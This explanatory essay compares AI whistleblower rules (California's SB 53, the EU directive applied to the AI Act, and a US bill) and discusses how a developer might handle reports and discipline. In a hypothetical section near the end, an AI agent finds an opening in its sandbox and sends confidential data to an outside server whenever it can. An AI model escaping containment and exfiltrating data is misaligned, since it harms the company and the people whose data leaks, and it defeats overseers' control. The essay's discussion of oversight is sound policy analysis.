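In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal. Newer rules partly fill that gap:

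| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Does it protect a private disclosure to an independent evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues in similar roles with authority to investigate or correct the problem | No |
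| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, trainees, former staff and job applicants | The company's internal channel, the responsible authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Only if the evaluator runs the company's internal channel |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | No |

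SB 53 covers a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the state's frontier AI rules, or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

Retaliation is often hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In the case of Wang, Korbak and Balesni, this rule could force OpenAI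 to produce the reasons it has kept private. But the law would probably cover only the concerns they raised inside the company, not their messages to Greenblatt.

The EU directive covers more kinds of worker but is narrower in that the report must concern a breach of the law. It may not cover reports of a dangerous practice that the AI Act permits. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe what they report, but their motive doesn't matter. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive also preserves the presumption of innocence and the right to a hearing for the people they accuse. It requires penalties for knowingly false reports, but not for honest mistakes.

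The US bill would cover reports of security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced it in May 2025, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It was still pending on 5 November.

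A sponsor's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It is unclear whether California's whistleblower protections would survive, because they are in its Labor Code, separate from its safety rules for developers.

None of these rules generally protects an employee who privately shows an evaluator a worrying transcript, even though an evaluator may understand it better than a state lawyer. Evaluators are not public authorities, and a company has a legitimate interest in knowing who holds its secrets. A developer can fill the gap by contract, listing the evaluators' staff as permitted recipients, stating which kinds of information need approval, and promising not to punish anyone who follows the list.

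### A true report from the person who caused the failure

Suppose a different employee, who thinks the programme is reckless, secretly opens the sandbox. The agent finds the opening and sends data to an outside server. The employee then reports to the state attorney general that the company's agent sends confidential data outside whenever it can. The report is true, but he leaves out that he opened the sandbox.

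The company should treat the finding as it would one from a stranger. Engineers should rerun the agent to see how often it attempts the transfer, and establish which parts of the failure the employee caused. He created the opening, but he may not have created the agent's tendency to use it, and he did not create the system that let one person make the change unseen. The company must fix those problems and meet any reporting deadline, even if it can prove his guilt.

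The employee remains responsible for opening the sandbox. Under SB 53, the company could dismiss him if it proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so for the tampering alone. The EU directive likewise leaves people liable for acts that were not necessary to reveal a breach, and he could have reported the weak controls without exploiting them. But neither law lets the company also punish him for the report.

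Different people should handle the finding and any discipline of the employee. Otherwise a manager embarrassed by the finding may exaggerate the employee's guilt, or a safety team grateful for the finding may excuse the employee.

Promising immunity to anyone who reports a failure would encourage people to stage one and take credit for reporting it. Refusing all leniency would also be harmful, because somebody who had made a dangerous change would have a strong reason to keep quiet while the danger continued. American aviation has a useful compromise in which a pilot who reports an accidental rule violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, but deliberate violations and crimes aren't covered.

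An AI developer could offer similar protection for honest errors. If the engineer had opened the sandbox by mistake and reported it the next morning, she should face no punishment. The employee who opened it on purpose could get a lighter penalty for confessing early and helping to limit the damage, but he should still lose his access.

The hardest case is an employee who opens the sandbox because managers have ignored her warnings, intending to prove her point with a harmless test. If she used dummy data and told the safety team exactly what she had done, she has broken a rule but has not staged an incident. The company might reasonably reprimand her. It should also investigate why managers ignored her warnings, and those managers should have no part in deciding her punishment.
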